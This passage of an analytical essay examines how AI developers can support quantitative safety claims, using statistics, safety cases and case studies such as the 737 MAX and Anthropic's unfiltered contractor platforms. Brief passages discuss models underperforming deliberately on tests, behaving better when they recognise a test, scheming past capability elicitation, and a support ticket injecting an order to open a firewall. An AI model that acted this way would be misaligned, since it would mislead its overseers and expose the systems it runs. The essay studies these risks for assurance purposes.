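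Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to justify deployment by comparing the added risk with competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for risk tolerance for this reason. Every company it assessed scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the total risk is tolerable when the marginal risk is small.

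**Open-weight models.** The case for measuring marginal risk is strongest when a developer proposes to publish a model that anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that publishing the model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap, widely available tools already do. But most evaluations don't systematically compare models with those tools, and a comparison made at release can go out of date. Users can remove safety training by training the model further, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the protections are weak. The framework therefore calls for explicit triggers for repeating the comparison. A new comparison can inform later releases, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

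### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice allows comparisons between models but restricts them much as the railway regulation does. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model for a particular large-scale risk, and then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In practice, this favours a developer's own earlier models, because developers rarely know that much about a competitor's.

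The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as access to new tools, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. An agent could therefore fail the comparison with unchanged test scores if it gained permission to run commands on customers' servers.

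These rules are stricter than "no worse than our competitors", but they share two weaknesses with 510(k). Models already on the market in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates. If each approved model can become the reference for the next, small increases in risk can also still add up. A developer could prevent that by comparing each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that independent evaluators fully tested.

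## How much evidence does the number need?

The server-agent claim is that severe outages occur in at most 1 in 100,000 runs, with 95% confidence. A test of 100,000 runs without a severe outage would be weak evidence for this, because an agent that causes them at exactly that rate still has a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

### The rule of three

Call the chance of a severe outage in a single run p. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to software that controls aircraft and reactors. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

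- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean runs.

An outage during the test raises that number, because the company then has to add the chance of one failure to the chance of none.

| Severe outages in the test | Runs needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Upper bound after 300,000 runs |
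|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1.0 per 100,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 1.6 per 100,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 2.6 per 100,000 |

The company has to fix the length of the test in advance. If it plans 300,000 runs, sees one outage and then extends the test to 474,000, an agent whose outage rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

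Repairing the agent after an outage causes more trouble than extending the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A cautious auditor would therefore restart the count at zero after a repair.

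The test can also reject agents that are well within the limit. An agent that fails at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance. A company that wants a 90% chance of passing needs an agent that fails about once in 2.8 million runs.

The company also cannot wait for evidence from live use. At 20,000 runs a month, 300,000 runs would take 15 months, but the claim expires after six. Six months without an outage would support a limit of only 1 in 40,000. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests on a copy of the servers, where the company can run many agents at once.

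### When 300,000 runs are worth fewer

A test team that writes 3,000 tasks and runs each one 100 times has 300,000 runs. If the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the team has learned about only 3,000 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Language models vary between runs, so the test is worth somewhere between 3,000 and 300,000 independent runs. Survey statisticians approximate this number by dividing the total runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300,000 runs count as about 27,500, and the bound weakens from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 9,200. The team can't estimate the correlation from a test in which nothing failed.

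Tests can also cover the wrong work. If 2% of the agent's production jobs are database migrations, and it causes a severe outage in 1 in 1,000 of them, migrations alone produce 2 outages per 100,000 runs. That is twice the agent's limit, yet a test that contained no migrations could show no failures. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction requires test cases that statistically resemble real use. Companies have managed this in some industrial settings, and later operation confirmed their predictions. But when Littlewood and Strigini wrote, nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment for use in another.

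An agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test is worse still. Volkswagen's diesel cars were designed to run their full emissions controls only when the software recognised a laboratory test, so no number of laboratory tests would have exposed them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect highly capable models to be able to underperform deliberately on tests of dangerous abilities. They add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model was trying to hide it.

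The server agent may take more care when it thinks somebody is watching. If it recognises nine test runs in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 30,000 of the 300,000 runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound is 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the runs establish no bound. More runs of the same kind would not help in either case. The company would need to make its tests indistinguishable from production, or collect its evidence in production.

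### Where testing runs out

British regulators derived the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by dividing up a target for accidents. By the rule of three, showing that the limit is met requires three billion flight hours without such a failure. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example would fly 75 million hours in its 25-year working life, so the test would need 40 such fleets.

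Butler and Finelli use a limit ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a system that just meets this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. One copy would take more than a million years to run that many hours, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

Running copies of an AI agent is far cheaper than running copies of a flight computer and its hardware, so a large company could do more testing than an aircraft manufacturer. It would still need a person or a program to check the result of each run, and Butler and Finelli observe that this checking often takes longer than the run itself. They allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, which would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Testing an AI agent usually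 can't be sped up this way, because a job that takes an hour in production will usually take an hour in a test.

Engineers have tried to get around the problem by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing multiplied the average time between failures by less than four. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only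 once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of redundant systems, which is valid only if they fail independently. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs and a second AI model misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying gives 1 in a million. Butler and Finelli found no experimental basis for assuming independence even between programs written by separate teams, and it seems less likely between two AI models that learned from much the same text.

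The rarer the harm, the more evidence a claim about it needs. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's 270 million miles are just short of the minimum for deaths, and a single death would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles.

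Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises against claiming ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate: "Best simply to give them up." By that standard, a rate of 1 in 100,000 runs is worth claiming, but no test could demonstrate the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million that an AI model contributes to a thousand deaths.

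### Adding what the engineers already know

A company usually knows something about an agent before testing it, such as that version 2 ran well for a year or that the agent can use only a dozen simple commands. The rule of three doesn't use this information. It also doesn't give the chance that the agent is under the limit, which is probably the number the signatory wants. Its "95% confidence" means that an agent over the limit would have failed the test at least 95% of the time.

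Bayesian methods do produce that chance, by starting from a prior belief and updating it with the test results. In describing the method, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the system's actual probability of failing, which an assessor will generally never know, from the assessor's own probability, which expresses what the evidence supports.

An optimistic prior is dangerous because someone who is already certain that the agent is safe needs no tests. A full prior also requires engineers to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which hardly anyone can do sincerely. Conservative Bayesian methods require much less. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from an expert's single claim about a failure probability and the expert's confidence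 in that claim. The analyst then makes the most pessimistic assumptions about everything the expert left unspecified.

For the server agent, let the engineers be 80% confident before testing that it fails no more than once in a million runs. The pessimistic reading puts the agent exactly at 1 in a million in that case. It puts the other 20% just above the limit of 1 in 100,000, where a bad agent is hardest to catch. Each clean run then counts slightly in favour of the good agent, and after n clean runs the odds are:

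(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × e^(n × 0.000009)

The exponent uses the difference between the two failure rates. A 95% chance of meeting the limit means odds of 19 to 1, and reaching those odds takes about 173,000 clean runs.

| Engineers' confidence, before testing, in 1 in a million or better | Clean runs needed for a 95% chance of meeting the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

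Engineers who are only 50% confident therefore need slightly more runs with this method than the rule of three requires. Those who are 90% confident can skip almost three quarters of the testing, so an auditor should ask where the 90% came from. A good answer would be a record of how often the same engineers were right when they were 90% confident about past agents. The prior must not be based on the test results, or the company will count them twice. The method still assumes that runs are independent and representative, so it doesn't account for an agent that recognises tests.

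### Risks that nobody can sample

No developer can release an AI model 300,000 times and count the attacks on power stations. For such risks, analysts write down how the harm would come about and estimate each part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

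attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 40 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $40 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the total roughly doubles, to $83 million. Errors multiply too, so an expert who estimates each factor at twice its real value overestimates the total sixteenfold.

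To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. The experts imagined that attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular benchmark task. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Using a form of the Delphi method, they then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, which produced a spread of possible yearly damage.

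The work was slow, with one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, requiring up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds. Where they could compare the two groups, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

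Some results look like artifacts of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, 2025 AI systems appeared to reduce the expected damage. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their tendency to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the figure for a world without it, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

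Averages also obscure the most important part of the risk, the chance of very bad outcomes. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. The researchers suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a stated amount, which is what an FN curve shows for deaths.

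### A phishing network, step by step

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows how analysts could build a Bayesian network for phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Analysts start with a sentence about intolerable risk and break it into variables, such as how well the AI writes and how well the company filters its email. Each variable becomes a node with a few possible states. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. The last node in the example represents whether an employee opens a malicious email.

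Their network is a sketch and gives no final risk figure, but a small version can illustrate the arithmetic. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in a phishing email that AI had researched and written for them, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The other figures in this example are invented. Half of the phishing emails sent to a company are AI-tailored, and its filter stops 90% of the ordinary ones but only 80% of the tailored ones.

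- Ordinary emails: 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.6% of all phishing emails sent
- Tailored emails: 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.54 = 5.4%
- Chance that a phishing email leads to a click: 6%

Without AI, the chance of a click would be 1.2%. The company can also use the network to reason backwards from a click to its cause. If an employee has clicked, the chance that the email was AI-tailored is 5.4 ÷ 6, or 90%. The company can also use the network to decide where to spend money, because a filter that stopped 97% of the tailored emails would cut the total chance of a click from 6% to about 1.4%.

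All of these results depend on the tables. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products, and recommend combining several kinds of source. They like Bayesian networks partly because the method can work with scarce data. This is an advantage, but it creates a risk for the signatory, because an expert's guess can fill in for missing data and the final 6% looks the same whether it came from a thousand incidents or one person's hunch.

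Jackson and colleagues propose, as one remedy, giving a network only what analysts knew before a real incident and checking whether it would have predicted what happened. They name two candidate incidents from 2025, an extortion campaign against 17 organisations and a spying operation in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. This check is not possible for catastrophes that have never happened.

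### Confidence in the argument itself

A number can also be wrong because the argument that produced it is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety case's author to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right 19 times in 20. Someone planning a picnic would want to know both the forecast and the forecaster's 95% success rate.

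They tested a method called Assurance 2.0 on a small part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five, and the shutdown must take no more than one. Each of these three claims also needs a justification for relying on its evidence, and another justification must show that the three together are enough, which makes seven items.

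The illustrative figures were 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the evidence for the three claims, with some doubt about the justifications. Multiplying all the confidences together gave about 20% overall. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven items (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues consider that level extremely hard to reach for even one item, and this argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

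The arithmetic is probably too harsh. It treats the items as independent, although the same team and budget may be responsible for all three claims. It also penalises thoroughness, because each extra step an author spells out lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 permits manual corrections for this, and recommends the calculation mainly for less critical systems. So a 20% result shouldn't be read as a one-in-five chance that the system is safe. The calculation is most useful for showing which item lowers the total most, which here is monitoring, at 60%.

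Barrett and colleagues also used a panel of simulated experts to estimate probabilities for specific objections to the template. The panel gave a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage a developer from shutting a model down, 69% that serious attacks would stay undisclosed and 19% that a model would scheme to get past the extra training that testers use to draw out its abilities. Ten repetitions produced similar answers. An outsider can rerun such a panel, which isn't possible with a developer's private judgement, but answers that are similar across repetitions can still be wrong.

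For very small risks, doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk that the argument calculates. Take a developer that estimates a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10 million and is 99% confident in its reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 1,000. The overall figure is then:

0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

That is a hundred times the estimate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Refining the estimate to 1 in 100 million would barely change the total. The developer would do better to let outsiders challenge the argument, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, or to make a weaker claim that it can support with more confidence.

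### Do such numbers mean anything?

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

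NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. By the rule of three, the 24 earlier successes were compatible with a loss rate as high as about 1 in 8, so they did not support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. By the programme's end in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

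Feynman objected to the lack of evidence behind this number, not to estimating risk numerically. His own estimate started from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. An auditor could easily have chosen between the two groups' estimates by asking each group to show its working.

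Collman and colleagues accuse AI developers of the opposite fault. They found that the safety frameworks five companies had published by early 2025 neither stated how much residual risk was acceptable nor included a plan for estimating it. They argue that the companies were still expressing great confidence by continuing to build more capable models, which makes sense only if the risk is low. They want developers to publish an estimate of total risk, including risk from causes nobody has thought of, even if the number is a guess. They also predict that honest figures would make further development look reckless. Readers who doubt that prediction can still accept the request, since a published estimate lets each side point to the part it disputes.

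A more recent objection comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises proposals to let companies deploy a model once outside auditors accept its safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the cases will rest on "unprincipled judgements". Auditors will tend to approve them because the pressure to continue is strong, and the public would get the same dangerous models with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

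Westover wants risk assessment to become a mature science. Until then, he prefers rules that don't depend on a risk estimate, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research. The six-month limit is also a judgement, but legislators would make it once, in public, and an inspector could verify compliance by checking dates. His objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, where the inputs are mostly opinion, and much weaker for the server agent, whose outages anyone can count.

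The best-known defence of quantitative risk assessment comes from nuclear engineering. In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), George Apostolakis argued that decisions should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Regulators should use the numbers alongside traditional requirements such as safety margins and backup systems. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is one such requirement. Apostolakis also argued that independent experts should review every assessment. Under this approach, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten does limited harm because no decision rests on it alone. The assessment may also reveal a possible accident that the designers had overlooked, even if the estimate is wrong.

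This answers Feynman's complaint better than Westover's. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on pumps and valves, and the traditional requirements they fall back on are well tested. AI developers have few such records, and their equivalent requirements are only a few years old. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify the reliability of ordinary software in at least one meaningful case, but he doubts that this is practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

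If the company can't defend a rate, it can put the threshold in words and keep the other four parts of the claim. The server-agent claim might then read:

> The company saw no severe outages in 120,000 test runs of version 3 of the agent, and considers them rare enough for production use. Staff engineers caused 4 severe outages in 200,000 changes in 2025. The agent cannot delete databases, and a person approves changes to payment systems. The claim holds for six months or until the model changes. The chief technology officer has accepted the remaining risk, which the company has not been able to quantify.

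An auditor could check whether the 120,000 runs took place, whether the agent had gained the power to delete databases and whether the six months had passed, but could not disprove "rare enough" any more than "low". The officer could work out from the rule of three that the tests do not rule out a rate of 1 in 40,000, and use that to decide whether to sign.

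## Under what conditions does the claim hold?

The server-agent claim that the officer signs lists two conditions: the agent cannot delete databases, and a person approves changes to payment systems. The outage rate also depends on many conditions that the claim does not list. If the company gave the agent new tools or moved its servers to another cloud provider, both listed conditions would still hold, but the test results would no longer apply to the agent that is running.

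*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, argues that a safety claim is meaningful only if it specifies the system, its intended use, the threats it covers and the assumptions behind it. Listing the surroundings and the tests separately gives five kinds of condition.

| Kind | Condition for the server agent | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 3, with the instructions, tools and permissions used in the tests | The vendor updates the underlying model without changing its name |
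| Permitted use | Routine configuration changes | An engineer has the agent migrate a database because a colleague is on holiday |
| Surroundings | Staff can undo a bad change within five minutes | The backups have been failing for weeks |
| People and attackers | Reviewers read each payment change, and only staff can instruct the agent | Reviewers get ten times as many changes and approve them unread |
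| Soundness of the tests | The test servers and tasks resemble production | The agent recognises the tests and takes more care in them |

The list of conditions needs an explicit entry for attackers because safety engineers often leave them out. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety arguments usually concern harm from the intended use of a system, not from hostile use. The server agent reads support tickets, which any customer can write. If a ticket contains text that looks like an order to open a firewall, the agent may obey it. A company that tested the agent only with honest tickets has no evidence about how it would respond to such a ticket.

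If a test is unsound, for example because the test servers were unlike production, the agent may still be safe, but the company no longer has grounds for its number. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in tests it had wrongly believed to be offline. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, has asked in a letter whether Anthropic can affirm that there were no others.

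A condition doesn't have to fail for long to matter. Suppose the agent causes 1 severe outage in 100,000 runs while staff can undo its changes quickly, and 1 in 1,000 while they can't. If the undo function is broken during 1% of runs, the overall rate is:

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 2 in 100,000

That is twice the limit, even though the condition holds 99% of the time. For the failures to add no more than a tenth of the limit, the undo function would have to work in at least 999 of every 1,000 runs.

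### Enforced conditions and assumptions

The company can try to stop the agent from deleting databases by writing "never delete a database" in the agent's instructions, or by running the agent under an account that has no permission to delete one. Only the account restriction enforces the condition. If the company relies on the written instruction, it is assuming that the agent will comply.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* illustrates this with a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails. An instruction not to disclose confidential details influences the model's output but doesn't limit what the agent is able to send. Further training can change the model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it either. If the charity runs 10,000 tests and sees no leaks, it knows that the agent did not leak in those tests. That is much weaker than a claim that the agent will not leak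 in use, and weaker still than a claim that it cannot. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with about one leak in every 3,300 uses, and no number of tests would establish "cannot". The server-agent claim contains the word "cannot", so an auditor should ask to see the account's permissions as well as the test log.

Readers can classify a condition by what happens when somebody tries to break it. The attempt fails and leaves a record if the company enforces the condition, but succeeds, perhaps without anyone noticing, if the company only assumes the condition holds.

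Many conditions are partly enforced and partly assumed. The company's software can hold back a payment change until a person clicks "approve", but it can't make that person read the change. Even the restriction on deleting databases depends on assumptions, such as that the agent can't find the password to a more powerful account. Enforcement replaces an assumption about how a language model will behave with one about how engineers have set up an access-control system, and the engineers can check that setup in minutes.

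Nobody can enforce conditions such as the skill of future attackers or a pilot's reaction time. A company can only assume them, watch for signs that the assumption is failing, and leave a margin in case it does.

### How engineers record conditions

Makers of driverless cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they have designed a car to drive itself. It can include areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The car should be able to detect each condition, so a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour is more useful than "no heavy rain". SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, also covers what happens when a car leaves its domain. Without a rule for this, the domain would mainly help to settle who was at fault after a crash. If fog takes a car outside its domain, and the car needs no human driver within that domain, it must reach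 a safe state, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

Railway suppliers face a different difficulty, because they don't control how others use their components. Under the European standard EN 50129, a supplier's safety case has to list safety-related application conditions, the rules that anyone who installs, operates or maintains the component must follow. The maker of a track sensor might set a maximum cable length and require a yearly inspection. The company that builds the sensor into a signalling system has to meet each condition itself or pass it on to the railway in its own safety case. It might keep to the maximum length when it lays the cable, and pass the yearly inspection on to the railway. A vendor that sold the server agent could give its customers a similar list, starting with the account permissions it used in its tests.

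At nuclear plants, operating limits come with tests and deadlines. Licences for US reactors include technical specifications, and a typical one covers the diesel generators that power safety systems if the grid fails. Staff must start each generator at least once every 31 days. If one doesn't work, they have 72 hours to repair it. If they miss that deadline, they must take the reactor out of power operation within six hours and reach cold shutdown within 36. Staff therefore don't have to work out during a fault how much a failed generator matters.

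Goal Structuring Notation, which is used to draw safety cases, has separate symbols for context and assumptions. A context node contains information that a claim depends on, such as the definition of a severe outage. An assumption node, an oval marked with an A, contains a statement that the author has deliberately left unsupported. Each is attached to a particular claim and applies to the argument beneath it, so a reader can see how much of the case depends on it. But the notation doesn't require anyone to be responsible for an assumption or to check it, and the diagram doesn't change when an assumption becomes false.

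A good record gives every condition an owner, a check and a consequence if it fails. For the server agent, it might look like this:

| Condition | Owner | Check | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account cannot delete databases | Head of databases | A program using the same permissions tries to delete a dummy database every night | The agent loses access automatically |
| A person reads every payment change | Head of payments | The security team plants 20 faulty changes a month among the real ones | The agent stops making payment changes |
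| The agent makes only routine changes | Operations manager | Weekly comparison of its jobs with a permitted list | Engineers take over the other jobs |
| Staff can undo a bad change within five minutes | Infrastructure manager | Weekly drill | The agent pauses until a drill succeeds |
| Only staff can instruct the agent | Head of security | Test attacks through support tickets | The agent can no longer read tickets |

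A check can exist but be too weak. If reviewers catch all 20 planted changes in a month, the upper confidence bound on the share of faulty changes they miss is 14%. A year without a miss, with 240 planted changes, would lower the bound to about 1.2%. The owner also needs the authority to act. A head of payments who has to persuade the sales director before pausing the agent will probably pause it too late.

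### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In its hazard analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the movement, pull the nose back up and correct the stabiliser, using the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser if necessary. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. On that basis, Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which allows about one occurrence per 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to recover, it would have classified this as "catastrophic". The limit would then have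 been 10,000 times stricter, and a design in which one faulty sensor could cause a crash would have been unacceptable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but had reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real aircraft, that fault also set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings and made the control column shake, which warns of a stall. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had considered repeated activations but reasoned that they were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each one before the next.

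On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another 157 people died on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. That crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't move the stabiliser by hand.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and it left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the pilots whose reactions the analysis relied on didn't know the system existed. They were responsible for meeting a condition they had never heard of, and the check on that condition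 left out most of what would make it fail.

After the first crash, the FAA still relied partly on this assumption when it ordered airlines to remind crews of the emergency procedure. In December 2018, it estimated internally that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not change the software, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The redesign the FAA approved in November 2020 relies less on pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't overcome it with the control column.

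### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic uses filters to stop its more capable models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The filters monitor users' messages and the model's answers, and block dangerous content. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's models made a "very low but not negligible" contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

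Anthropic acknowledged that its argument rested on several key assumptions. It expected a non-expert attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a brief lapse in protection would be of limited use. It had previously estimated that highly effective, publicly known ways to defeat the filters would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it knew of none in the preceding six months or more. In a footnote, it judged filter outages to be worse than a publicly known bypass but expected them to be rare.

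The filters had already been off for nine months for one group of users. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August *Risk Report* (2026), and Constantin (2026) described it in detail in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

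The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem. In a nuclear plant, the equivalent would be a single switch that disabled both the diesel generator and its monthly test.

In February, Anthropic had listed the users it deliberately exempted from the filters: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, security-cleared users of a government product, and a few hundred others. The contractors outnumbered the life sciences exemptions five to one. They averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and most could hold open-ended conversations, so at least some had the sustained access that Anthropic considered most dangerous.

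Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check whether the filters blocked the same content everywhere. Its description of the check doesn't mention the contractor platforms. If Anthropic had sent the same prompts through those platforms in May 2025, it would probably have found the gap within days, but it would first have needed a list of every way people could reach the models.

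After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine everything the contractors had written. According to Constantin, it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate tests of the models' safety. This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence that no careful attacker split a project into innocent-looking questions, which a model searching for harmful content could miss.

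Anthropic's February risk rating of "very low" had no number attached, but it depended on filters that were not running for 50,000 people. Anthropic then changed the rating to "low", as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It did not need to find a weapon or a victim first. Written conditions can therefore make it possible to correct even a vaguely worded claim.

Anthropic's main remaining worry is that similar gaps exist elsewhere, and thezvi agrees that this is the right worry. If someone reported getting past the filters, thezvi thinks there would be a good chance that they had found a route without filters rather than fooled the filters.

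### Does a general-purpose model have a boundary?

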